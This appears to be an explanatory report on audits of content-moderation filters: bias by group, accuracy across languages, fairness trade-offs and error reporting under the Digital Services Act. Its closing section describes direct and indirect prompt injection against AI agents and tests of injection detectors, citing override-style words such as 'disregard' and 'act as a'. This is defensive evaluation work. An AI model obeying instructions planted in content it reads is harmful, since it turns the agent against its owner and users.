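A swap test changes only the group named in a sentence, so a difference in scores can't arise because the texts about one group were harder to classify. Hartmann and colleagues chose 34 pairs of words, such as "Muslim" and "Christian" or "gay" and "straight". They compared scores on 25,738 pairs of template sentences, based on ones Dixon and colleagues wrote to test Jigsaw's classifier, and on 9,190 pairs made from HateXplain posts.

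They subtracted the score of the sentence about the marginalised group from the score of its counterpart. A negative result means that the marginalised group's name raised the score. These examples are averages over the services:

| Sentence | Score | Counterpart | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being Muslim is fun | 0.42 | Being Christian is fun | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Being LGBTQIA+ is fun | 0.31 | Being straight is fun | 0.25 | −0.06 |
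| Being Black is fun | 0.31 | Being white is fun | 0.33 | +0.02 |
| Being Asian is fun | 0.21 | Being white is fun | 0.33 | +0.12 |

Whether a score counts as biased depends on the counterpart's score. The sentences about Black and LGBTQIA+ people both scored 0.31, but only the LGBTQIA+ score counts as biased, because the counterpart sentences with "straight" scored lower than those with "white".

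Across the whole test, names for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores in every service and both sets of sentences. The word "gay" raised them by an average of 0.24. With a threshold of 0.5, an increase of that size would get a harmless sentence flagged if it started at 0.30, because its score would rise to 0.54, but not if it started at 0.10. Swap tests therefore measure score shifts that can cause errors, but the number of errors depends on the threshold.

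OpenAI's filter had the smallest differences overall. Amazon's had the largest, for Muslim and Jewish people, even though its error rates were among the lowest. These differences disappeared on hateful sentences, probably because the rest of the sentence had already raised the score close to its maximum.

Swapping words in real posts can also produce nonsense. One swap turned a HateXplain post about "the Muslim world" attacking Christians into one about the Christian world attacking Christians. The templates avoid this problem but are much simpler than real posts.

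In a later study, *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models from Chinese companies as hate-speech classifiers, using the suite of short test cases in *HateCheck* (2020). One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. The gap was smaller in a swap test. On sentences that differed only in the group's name, the model's FPR for Black people was 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other groups. Much of the original gap came from reclaimed slurs, which *HateCheck* includes for only some groups.

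The gaps in missed hate were more persistent. Another model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups. It described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. The gap was still 6.7 points after Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic, and the drop was small enough to be chance. All four models still had balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hateful items caught and the share of harmless items passed) above 95%.

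### Which words raise a score

Hartmann's team also used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to a wrong verdict. SHAP hides different combinations of words and averages the change in score that each word causes.

Suppose the filter scores the invented text "gay wedding" at 0.55, "gay" alone at 0.45, "wedding" alone at 0.05, and the text with both words hidden at 0.05. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.40 if it is added first and by 0.50 if it is added second, so its contribution is the average, 0.45. Adding "wedding" raises the score by 0 if it is added first and by 0.10 if it is added second, so its contribution is 0.05. The two contributions add up to the full rise from 0.05 to 0.55.

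The number of combinations doubles with each extra word, so the researchers analysed only the ToxiGen and HateXplain texts that the services had misclassified. This still took more than a million queries.

In harmless texts that OpenAI flagged, the words that raised scores most included "gay", "muslim", "christians" and "jews". For Google's filter, 26 of the 50 words that raised scores most were names for groups. Dixon and colleagues had already found that group names raised the scores of harmless texts in Jigsaw's first classifiers. In hateful texts that the services missed, the influential words included "lucky", "health" and "brave", so an insult in friendly language could go undetected.

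SHAP shows what a filter reacts to but not why. The researchers suspect that the training data contain too many hateful examples with these names, but they had no access to the data.

### Counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and implicit hate

Counter-speech quotes or describes hate in order to oppose it, and reclaimed slurs are slurs that members of the insulted group use among themselves. Filters that depend on hateful words should wrongly flag both, and should miss implicit hate, which doesn't use those words. *HateCheck* had already found that classifiers consistently misjudged counter-speech.

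To see how often these cases caused errors, two of the researchers read a random sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 misses from the five services and sorted them by type:

| Type of error | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of false positives** | | | | | |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
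| Other harmless uses of slurs | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| **Share of misses** | | | | | |
| Implicit hate | 23% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 24% |
| Unfamiliar names for a group | 15% | 8% | 9% | 12% | 8% |

These percentages are shares of each service's errors, so they do not show how often a service flags counter-speech or reclaimed slurs. Google's 0% for reclaimed slurs may only mean that its filter flagged so many other harmless texts that no reclaimed slurs turned up in the sample.

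The researchers also found that some of the apparent errors they read were due to wrong labels. They judged 13% of Perspective's sampled false positives and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful, and 7% to 12% of each service's sampled misses to be harmless. They were unsure about another 9% to 18%.

Better labels would not settle every case, because whether a slur is reclaimed depends on who is speaking, and the services receive only the text. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was anti-Black, the general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average hate scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation endpoint gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. The study treats such sentences as implicit hate, so OpenAI's scores are too low by its standard, but Claude's would be too high on a forum where members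 of the group use the word for themselves.

### Twitch's filter in a live chat

The live-streaming site Twitch gives streamers a chat filter called AutoMod. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested it in Twitch's real interface in December 2024 and January 2025. They opened streams that nobody else could see. One bot posted messages, a second recorded which ones appeared, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod held back and why. Twitch repeatedly banned the bots, so the researchers needed 30 developer accounts.

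The main test used more than 107,000 comments from four data sets, with AutoMod's discrimination filters at their strictest setting.

| Data set | Hateful messages passed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate, written to fool classifiers | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 94% | 3% |
| All | 78% | 16% |

AutoMod relied heavily on slurs to detect hateful messages. When the researchers took 110 hateful messages that it had passed and replaced the name of the group with a slur, it blocked all 110. Small changes to spelling or spacing cut the share blocked from 100% to as little as 4%, although AutoMod still recognised most disguised versions of the best-known slurs.

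Twitch's rules allow sensitive words in an educational or empowering context. To test whether its AutoMod filter follows this rule, Shukla and colleagues had a language model write harmless sentences using each of 20 sensitive phrases from the Social Bias Inference Corpus. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest one. It also held back the message "All LGBTQ people should live freely". The researchers chose phrases that were likely to be wrongly blocked, so AutoMod should block a far smaller share of harmless messages in ordinary chat.

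AutoMod's results by group again varied with the data set. It protected people with mental disabilities better than most other groups overall, but on some data sets it let through 98% of the hate aimed at them. Some messages disappeared before reaching AutoMod, probably because another Twitch filter had removed them. This happened most often with hate about sex, sexuality and gender, so AutoMod's own recall for those messages is hard to isolate.

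In a comparison with AutoMod, seven openly available language models were given Twitch's guidelines as a written policy. Each model reached a recall of at least 0.69, while AutoMod's recall was 0.24. Live chat needs very fast decisions, which may partly explain Twitch's choice of filter, but the comparison suggests that current technology can detect implicit hate.

### Why OpenAI came out both well and badly

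*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared OpenAI's filter with Perspective, Google's Natural Language API and a filter from Clarifai. It found OpenAI's filter the least fair and the Natural Language API the fairest, almost the reverse of the ranking by Hartmann's team.

The main reason is that Achara and Chhabra measured demographic parity, the difference between the share of comments flagged for a minority group and for a majority group. For OpenAI's filter, this gap was 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. These are differences in flag rates, not error rates. If 30% of the comments about gay people and 17% of those about straight people were toxic, a filter that made no mistakes would still have a 13-point gap.

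A second measure compared only comments that another classifier had rated as negative towards the group. This makes the comments about different groups more alike, but a negative comment can still be abusive or harmless.

Google's filter scored well on fairness because it flagged a large share of all comments. Its 16 categories include subjects such as health, religion and politics, and the study counted a comment as unsafe if any category scored at least 0.5. A filter that flags nearly all comments treats every group alike on this measure. So does one that decides by coin flip, which the researchers used as their example of perfect fairness. Google's results were close to those of a coin flip.

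The fairness results also depended on the threshold for flagging text. The study used OpenAI's own true-or-false flags but a threshold of 0.5 for the other services. When the researchers raised that threshold to 0.7, which is closer to Jigsaw's advice, Perspective became fairer and Google became less fair.

The choice of data explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies' rankings. Both studies appear to have used comments from the same Jigsaw release, which Hartmann's team calls Civil Comments. On those comments, OpenAI was third of five in Hartmann's audit, behind Perspective for every group, and weakest on texts about LGBTQIA+ people. Its good overall result came from other data sets and from the swap test. The two studies' results are therefore more similar than their rankings suggest. Hartmann's audit is more useful for customers who define bias as a difference in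 error rates.

Achara and Chhabra also tested whether rewording a comment changed the verdict. After a language model paraphrased the comments, the share that OpenAI flagged shifted by 20 to 32 percentage points, compared with 5 to 13 for Clarifai. Some of these shifts were justified, because the paraphrases often softened the insult. For example, "You are a NASTY WOMAN" became "You are one fierce woman". The researchers checked 300 harmful comments by hand and found that paraphrasing had made 35 of them harmless.

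### Why a filter cannot be fair in every sense

Customers who agree to compare error rates might want harmless messages about each group to be equally likely to be flagged (equal FPR), abuse of each group to be equally likely to be caught (equal recall), and a score of 0.8 to indicate the same probability of abuse for every group (calibration within each group). A filter generally can't do all three if the base rate of abuse differs between groups.

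Suppose a filter scores every message either 0.8 or 0.05 and flags those scored 0.8. It is calibrated for groups A and B, so for each group, 80% of messages scored 0.8 are hateful and 5% of those scored 0.05 are. Each group is the subject of 10,000 messages, and 20% of those about group A and 8% of those about group B are hateful.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful messages | 2,000 | 800 |
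| Messages flagged | 2,000 | 400 |
| Hateful messages flagged | 1,600 | 320 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 400 | 80 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| FPR | 5.0% | 0.9% |

A flagged message is equally likely to be hateful whether it is about A or B. But a harmless message about A is almost six times as likely to be flagged as one about B, and the filter misses 60% of the hate against B, compared with 20% of the hate against A.

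If the vendor changed the filter so that B also had 80% recall and a 5% FPR, the filter would flag 640 hateful and 460 harmless messages about B. Precision for B would fall to 58%, so its score of 0.8 would no longer mean 80%. The precision formula, rewritten as odds, shows why:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × recall / FPR

If recall and FPR are the same for both groups, the last fraction is the same too. Precision must then differ if the groups have different base rates π, unless the filter never flags a harmless message.

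The same conflict arises for filters with many possible scores. Recall and FPR may match at one threshold by chance. But if they match at every threshold, a message with a given score must have a different probability of being hateful in each group, unless the filter separates hateful from harmless messages perfectly.

Hartmann and colleagues gave every group a base rate of 50%, which makes groups easier to compare but hides this conflict. The conflict appears in real traffic, where some groups attract more abuse than others, and a customer has to decide which difference matters most. Equal FPR protects people who write about a group, while equal recall protects its members from abuse. Calibration helps moderators who use the scores to decide what to review first.

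### Tipping points that differ by group

Fasching and Lelkes looked for unequal treatment of groups in how systems turn a score into a verdict. They generated 958,500 hateful sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with the same insults and calls to action, so that each group was named in the same 7,668 sentences. They ran the sentences through seven systems: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and four general-purpose language models.

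For each group, the researchers estimated a tipping point, the score at which a system is as likely to call a sentence hateful as not. The language models' tipping points varied. Mistral Large's was about 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o called almost every sentence containing certain slurs hateful, so their tipping points for those slurs were close to zero.

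The two moderation endpoints each used the same flagging threshold for all groups, about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.629 for Mistral. OpenAI does not document its threshold, but 0.40 is consistent with the sample response in its launch announcement.

A filter that uses the same threshold for every group can still treat groups unequally, because its scores can differ by group. If the same insult scores 0.45 when aimed at one group and 0.35 when aimed at another, a threshold of 0.40 flags only the first. On sentences that were identical except for the target, OpenAI's filter gave an average score of 0.814 for Christians and 0.417 for "woke people".

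Whether that difference is a fault depends on the policy. Many hate-speech rules protect religion but not political opinion, and a filter that follows them should score these sentences differently. Different scores for groups that the same policy protects are harder to defend. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the researchers are now comparing the scores with human judgements, which could help show which system is wrong when two disagree.

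Comparisons between vendors need more caution. Perspective gave the sentences about Christians an average score of 0.588, well below OpenAI's 0.814, but the two scores are on different scales. A site using Perspective could flag as many of these sentences as one using OpenAI's filter if it lowered its threshold.

### Which results still apply

Each audit covers the filter versions available to its researchers at the time. Hartmann's team repeated its error-rate and swap tests after about three months and got consistent results, so the faults were not temporary. But OpenAI released its current moderation model on 26 September 2024, less than six weeks after the team's last queries. Achara and Chhabra used "text-moderation-007", which OpenAI retired in October 2025.

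Only Fasching and Lelkes tested "omni-moderation-latest", the alias for the model that OpenAI apparently still offers. Their results are therefore the most relevant to OpenAI's current customers, although they cover only artificial sentences. Once Perspective closes, the findings on it will no longer matter to websites, but they will still matter for research that used its scores.

Shukla and colleagues sent their findings to Twitch before publication, so Twitch may have changed AutoMod since. The 2026 test by Wang and Song covers newer models but none of the commercial services in the 2025 audits. It shows that newer models can have the same faults as older ones, since researchers had reported in 2021 that classifiers missed more hate against women.

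Customers can repeat much of this work on the version of the filter they use. Swap tests need only a list of sentences and ordinary access to the filter, and customers can write the sentences in the style of their own users. Analysing single words takes far more queries, which is one reason Hartmann's team calls for cheaper ways to audit.

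## Accuracy across languages

Most of the audits described so far used English text. Filters can make very different errors in other languages, and a vendor's list of supported languages gives customers little idea of how many to expect. Most of the independent evidence concerns Perspective, which scored German text too high, missed a common Hindi insult and was poor at detecting hateful Turkish tweets.

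### What vendors claim

Most vendors say which languages their filter accepts and which they have tested it in, but not how accurate it is in each one. Customers need those accuracy figures to estimate how often the filter will make errors.

| Filter | Languages the vendor says it tested | What it says about other languages | Accuracy by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 40, in 2024 | Nothing in the launch announcement | AUPRC on an internal test |
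| Microsoft Content Safety | 8 | The service can work in them | None |
| Google Model Armor | 9 | The filters can work, but quality might vary | None |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Standard tier | 84 entries, 17 of them tuned | Guardrails are ineffective | None |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Classic tier | 3 | Guardrails are ineffective | None |

Microsoft names eight languages in which it specifically trained and tested its Content Safety models. In a post about the text filter, it also mentions more than 100 languages, but these are the languages in the training data. Microsoft also says the filter can handle messages that mix languages. Its example describes in English how to twist a man's arm and punch him in the face, then ends in French, so a filter that understood no French could still flag it.

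Amazon has the longest list of supported languages. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* separates languages for which AWS tuned and tested its models from those for which it only tested them. AWS does not publish the test results, so the filters could have performed poorly in a listed language. The default Classic tier covers only English, French and Spanish, and AWS calls it ineffective in unsupported languages such as German.

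Google Cloud tested Model Armor's injection detector and moderation classifier in nine languages. In March 2026, Google announced an improved translation process for non-English requests, so Model Armor apparently translates some text before filtering it. If the translation softens a threat, even an accurate English filter could miss it.

Amazon and Google each publish a single list of supported languages for both moderation and prompt injection detection. The two tasks differ because an injection can be a polite request with no offensive words. The independent tests below cover only hate and toxicity, so their results may not apply to injection detectors.

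### OpenAI's gains in forty languages

OpenAI comes closest to the third claim. When it launched its current moderation model in September 2024, it compared the model with its predecessor in 40 languages on an internal test set of difficult examples. Results improved by 42% overall, and they improved in 39 of the 40 languages. The gain was 70% for languages with little training data, such as Khmer and Swati. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times).

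Large multiples partly reflect how bad the old model was. AUPRC cannot exceed 1, so a 6.4-fold gain in Telugu means the old model scored at most 0.16. The multiple alone does not give the new score, since rises from 0.05 to 0.32 and from 0.15 to 0.96 are both 6.4-fold.

OpenAI also reports that the new model scored higher in ten languages, including English, than the old model did in English. This suggests that the new model's scores in the other 30 languages were still below the old model's English score. Even the ten scores may not be directly comparable, because the announcement doesn't give the base rate for each language.

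### German text scored too high

In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) ran Perspective on about 2.7 million random tweets from 11 European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 0.023 in the other countries.

To check whether German tweets score higher simply because German speakers are ruder on Twitter, the researchers machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German version scored higher by a median of 0.085. At a threshold of 0.7, a site would have removed about ten times as many of the German tweets as of their translations.

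Machine translation can soften insults, which would also produce a gap, but Italian tweets scored about the same after translation into English. When the researchers translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English summaries of the same pages.

The pattern of the scores also points to a fault in the model. Ten exact values made up more than 10% of the German scores, whereas scores in other languages were spread smoothly. The researchers ruled out letters such as "ä" and "ß" as the cause and found no particular words that explained the repeated values. They could not inspect the model to find the actual cause.

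Nobody labelled the tweets, so the study does not give a false positive rate for German. It also reports that the gap was widest for tweets with the highest German scores, but choosing texts for their high scores exaggerates the drop when they are rescored, as happened with RealToxicityPrompts.

### One threshold for several languages

Suppose a filter screens 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful messages in each of three hypothetical languages, A, B and C. In B, it ranks messages as well as it does in A but gives them higher scores, as Perspective seems to have done in German. In C, it is worse at telling harmful messages from harmless ones.

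| Language and threshold | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.7 | 80 | 100 | 80% | 1% | 44% |
| B at 0.7 | 92 | 400 | 92% | 4% | 19% |
| C at 0.7 | 40 | 100 | 40% | 1% | 29% |
| B at 0.85 | 80 | 100 | 80% | 1% | 44% |
| C at 0.4 | 80 | 1,200 | 80% | 12% | 6% |

With a shared threshold of 0.7, a harmless message in language B is four times as likely to be flagged as one in language A. The customer can correct this by raising the threshold for B to 0.85. No threshold makes the filter accurate in language C. Lowering it to 0.4 raises recall to 80%, but the filter then flags 12 times as many harmless messages as in A.

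Some researchers have set a threshold for a single language. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a study of about 20 million Hindi posts, counts a post as toxic if its Perspective score is at least 0.2, far below the usual 0.5 to 0.7. The lower threshold is meant to catch more toxic posts, but it also needs to be tested on harmless posts to see how many it wrongly flags. The study compares its threshold with other ways of detecting harmful content.

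Separate thresholds also require the customer to know each message's language. That is difficult for a short message or one that mixes two languages.

### A day of tweets in eight languages

Researchers need labels on a random sample to find out how filters rank real posts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled 240,000 tweets from all those posted in one 24-hour period in September 2022, with 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users mostly write in English. Three trained annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided the final label.

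Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, later expanded the collection to 540,000 tweets. Both studies tested Perspective's "identity attack" score, the one closest to hate speech. The table gives its AUPRC, along with the number of hateful tweets among the roughly 30,000 random tweets per language in the 2026 study:

| Language | Academic test sets | *HateCheck* | Random tweets, 2024 study | Random tweets, 2026 study | Hateful tweets, 2026 study |
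|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 181 |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 97 |
| German | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 74 |
| Portuguese | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 32 |
| Indonesian | 0.66 | – | 0.11 | 0.08 | 37 |
| Arabic | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 76 |
| English | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 58 |
| Turkish | 0.31 | – | 0.07 | 0.02 | 151 |

AUPRC is much lower on random tweets than on the test sets in nearly every language, partly because hate is much rarer on Twitter, which lowers AUPRC even when detection is no worse. The filters still do poorly on random tweets. In the 2024 study, none had both precision and recall above 50% at any threshold, in any language or country.

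Base rates also complicate comparisons between languages. In the 2024 study, only 0.4% of English tweets were hateful, compared with 1.0% of German ones, so guessing would give a lower AUPRC in English. Perspective's English AUPRC was surprisingly low, but it was about 25 times what guessing would give, compared with 19 times in German, so Perspective was not clearly worse at ranking English tweets.

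Turkish had the lowest AUPRC in the 2026 study, even though it had more hateful tweets than any language except French, which should have made a high AUPRC easier to reach. Perspective does not officially support Turkish, but it still returned scores for the researchers. A customer who assumed that getting a score meant the language was supported would have had a very weak filter.

The order of the other languages is less certain because it depends on few hateful tweets, only 32 in Portuguese. Different definitions of hate may explain some of the differences between the two columns for random tweets. The 2026 study followed Twitter's own policy, while the earlier one also counted attacks on political groups.

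Models that take a written policy need no labelled examples in each language, but they can still be inaccurate. Tonneau and colleagues tried two small general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, with a short prompt. Both did worse than Perspective on random tweets in every language, and Aya, which its developers designed to be multilingual, did no better overall than Llama. In the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues gave a much stronger model, GPT-5.1, a full definition of hate speech. It found much of the hate speech, but with very low precision. Models built specifically as safety filters may do better.

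Human review is more expensive when a filter ranks tweets poorly. If moderators reviewed the 10% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find 70% to 90% of the hate in most of the languages and countries in the 2024 study, but only about 40% in Turkish. The 2026 study simulated how many moderators Twitter would need to prevent most users' exposure to hate. About 1,000 were enough for a large reduction in German, but Arabic required at least ten times as many, partly because of the volume of tweets.

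### Why some languages do worse

Tonneau and colleagues found little evidence that a shortage of labelled examples explains why filters are less accurate in some languages. Across their 12 languages and countries, the amount of public labelled data did not significantly predict Perspective's or other filters' best results (a correlation of −0.47). A better predictor was whether the data covered the groups that people attacked in that language or country (0.76). English has the most public data, for example, but that data contains little of the political hate that is common in English tweets.

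Twelve data points are a small sample for this comparison, and differences in base rates may have affected both correlations. The researchers also chose only languages that already had hate-speech data and models, so a shortage of examples could still be the main problem in languages such as Khmer.

The finding suggests a limit to translated training data. A vendor can translate English examples into Hindi cheaply, but the translations will still contain attacks on the groups that English speakers target. Caste-based hatred, which appeared only in the Indian tweets, would remain rare in the training data however many examples the vendor translated.

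Ordinary swearing also lowers filters' precision, more in some languages than in others. Filters often give high scores to offensive tweets that attack no protected or political group, because these tweets share words with hate speech. Such tweets were 19 times as common as hateful ones in Portuguese but only 2.5 times as common in French. A filter with the same recall and the same tendency to confuse swearing with hate in both languages would therefore have lower precision in Portuguese.

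#### Mixed languages and Latin script

Filters can also miss insults when people switch languages within a sentence or write Hindi in Latin letters. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Baker and colleagues, 2021) reports that Perspective scored an English sentence containing a strong Hindi insult at 0.10, and the same sentence with the equivalent English insult at 0.97.

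The insult was in Latin letters, so the example does not show how Perspective scored Hindi in its own script. Hindi has no single standard spelling in Latin letters, so each word's training examples are spread over several spellings. The paper spells this insult in two ways. AWS also treats the two scripts separately, and lists Hindi in Latin script for denied topics but not for its content filters. An Indian customer therefore can't assume that support for Hindi includes Hindi in Latin letters, which is how many users type it.

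One sentence from 2021 is weak evidence of how common such misses are, and Jigsaw introduced a new generation of its model the following year. In the rest of the study, Ghosh and colleagues collected 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, and looked for words that were unusually common in the tweets from each country that scored as toxic. They put these words into 33 template sentences, such as "I really dislike [person]", to see which ones changed the score. People from each country then rated how offensive the words were.

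In India, the filter scored some words too high and others too low. One group of words, which included "muslim" and "hindu", raised scores, although Indian raters found the group no more offensive than words that barely affected scores. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. "Presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists, raised scores only slightly, although raters found words of its kind offensive.

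#### Dialects of one language

A single result for English can mislead because scores vary by country. In *HateDay*, Perspective's AUPRC on English tweets was 0.43 for India, 0.12 for the United States and 0.09 for both Kenya and Nigeria. Much of India's higher score probably comes from hate speech being more common in its sample, at 1.7% of tweets compared with 0.5% in the United States and 0.3% in Nigeria.

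Comparing two filters on the same tweets avoids this problem. On the Nigerian tweets, a classifier trained on Nigerian data had an AUPRC of 0.31, more than three times Perspective's. It had an advantage because its training and test labels partly shared a definition of hate. Even so, the gap suggests that a filter trained for a country can find hate that a general English filter misses.

Dialects also differ within a country. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective disproportionately flagged African American English, as academic classifiers did.

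### Accuracy reports under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish some of the accuracy figures that vendors leave out. Under Article 15, services must report on their content moderation at least once a year, with exceptions for small companies, and those that use automated tools must include indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months and to break down the accuracy indicators by official language of the member states.

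The duty applies to platforms, not to the vendors that rent filters to them. It also does not cover languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian, even though many people in Europe use them.

Figures for each language can reveal gaps that a total hides. The large platforms must also report how many moderators they have for each language. Tonneau and colleagues used the numbers X filed in 2023 to estimate that its moderators could review about 25% of hateful tweets in German but only about 1% in Spanish.

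Accuracy indicators are harder to use because the Act does not define an error rate. A platform could, for instance, report the share of automated removals that it reversed after users appealed, which can be far from the FPR. Suppose a platform uses the example filter from earlier, with 95% recall and a 1% FPR on a million messages, and automatically removes all 14,700 flagged messages, of which 9,950 are harmless. Users appeal the removal of 500 harmless and 300 harmful messages, and the platform restores 400 of the harmless ones. It would then report a reversal rate of 2.7%, although the filter's FPR is 1%.

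| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removals reversed on appeal | 400 / 14,700 | 2.7% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 400 / 800 | 50% |
| Removals that were wrong | 9,950 / 14,700 | 68% |
| FPR | 9,950 / 995,000 | 1% |

A platform that used the first figure could report 97.3% accuracy, although about two-thirds of its removals were wrong. The first figure is low because few people appealed. It is not an FPR, because it divides by removals instead of by all harmless messages. It also omits the 250 harmful messages that the filter missed, since nobody appeals against a message staying up.

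Appeal rates can also differ by language. If the platform explained its appeals process badly in Estonian, and Estonian speakers appealed half as often but won the same share of appeals, the reported error rate would fall from 2.7% to 1.4% even though the filter hadn't changed. To publish the actual false positive rate for Estonian, the platform would have to label a random sample of Estonian messages, including ones the filter passed.

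## Tests of prompt-injection detectors

The audits by group and language covered hate and toxicity, not prompt injections. A prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the person using an AI system types instructions meant to override those set by the system's owner. In an indirect injection, someone else plants the instructions in material the system will read later, such as an email, web page or product review.

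Two studies from September and October 2026 measured how often injection detectors flag harmless text. In both, some detectors did extremely well on one set of texts but flagged a large share of the harmless text in another.

### How false alarms add up in an agent

To protect an agent against indirect injections, a service can screen every tool output before the agent reads it, and one task can produce many outputs. If a single flagged output stops the task, the share of harmless tasks stopped is:

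share of tasks stopped = 1 − (1 − FPR)^n

Here n is the number of tool outputs in the task, and the formula assumes that false alarms are independent of one another.

| FPR | 4 outputs | 20 outputs | 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

A false-positive rate of 1% would stop almost one in five harmless tasks with 20 outputs if false alarms were independent. They often cluster in the same tasks, which makes the true share somewhat lower.

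### A high F1 with many false alarms

Shire and Kim trained three injection detectors for their benchmark, PIDS-Bench, and tested them on 3,918 other texts from the same sources as the training texts. About half of the test texts were attacks. The best detector, a version of the small language model DeBERTa, reached an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.988 and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts.

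The researchers then gave the detectors 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, system prompts or the behaviour of AI models without trying to override anything. They took 872 from public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, choosing them by subject and not by whether a detector had flagged them. They prepared the other 600 to provoke false alarms. The DeBERTa detector flagged 31.4% of the public prompts and 48.1% of the prepared ones. Two people independently checked whether 200 of the prompts were harmless and disagreed on only one, so wrong labels cannot explain these rates.

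The 31.4% is not an estimate of the FPR on ordinary traffic, which contains far fewer prompts about security. If 2% of a service's harmless messages resembled the public prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary test, the detector's total FPR would be about 1.8% instead of 1.2%, and that 2% would cause about a third of the false alarms. A support desk for security software would see the problem far more often than a recipe site would.

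Even without such prompts, precision depends on how common attacks are. The DeBERTa detector, at the thresholds the researchers tuned for it, would have a precision of 89% if one text in ten were an attack, but 7% if one in a thousand were.

The simplest of the three detectors weighs single words and pairs of words, so the researchers could look up which ones raised its scores. They included "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system". A harmless request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.85. Group names had similarly raised the scores of harmless sentences in moderation classifiers. A basic keyword matcher, included for comparison, caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the harmless security-related prompts.

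The researchers could not inspect the internals of the DeBERTa detector in the same way, but its errors suggest that phrasing affects its decisions too. It flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that used explicit instructions, such as "act as a", and 24.7% of the others.

### Why a new threshold did not help

Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms, but Shire and Kim found no threshold from 0 to 1 that kept F1 at 0.95 or more on the ordinary test while flagging at most 10% of the public security-related prompts. This was true of all three detectors, in all five training runs of each. With F1 at 0.95 or more, the lowest FPR on the public prompts averaged 22.6% for the DeBERTa detector, 24.1% for the word-based one and 27.7% for the third, a version of DistilBERT.

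In one training run, the DeBERTa detector scored 32% of the harmless security-related prompts at 0.9 or higher and almost none in the middle of the range. A threshold high enough to pass those prompts would also pass many attacks. Recalibrating the scores could not solve this either, because it kept the texts in the same order from lowest score to highest.

### What hard negatives fixed

Retraining can change the order of the scores. The researchers retrained two of the detectors after adding 419 hard negatives (prepared examples of harmless text about security) to the training data. None of the added examples appeared in the tests.

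| | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the ordinary test | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| FPR on prepared prompts | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| FPR on public prompts | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1 on medical, legal, financial and code text | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

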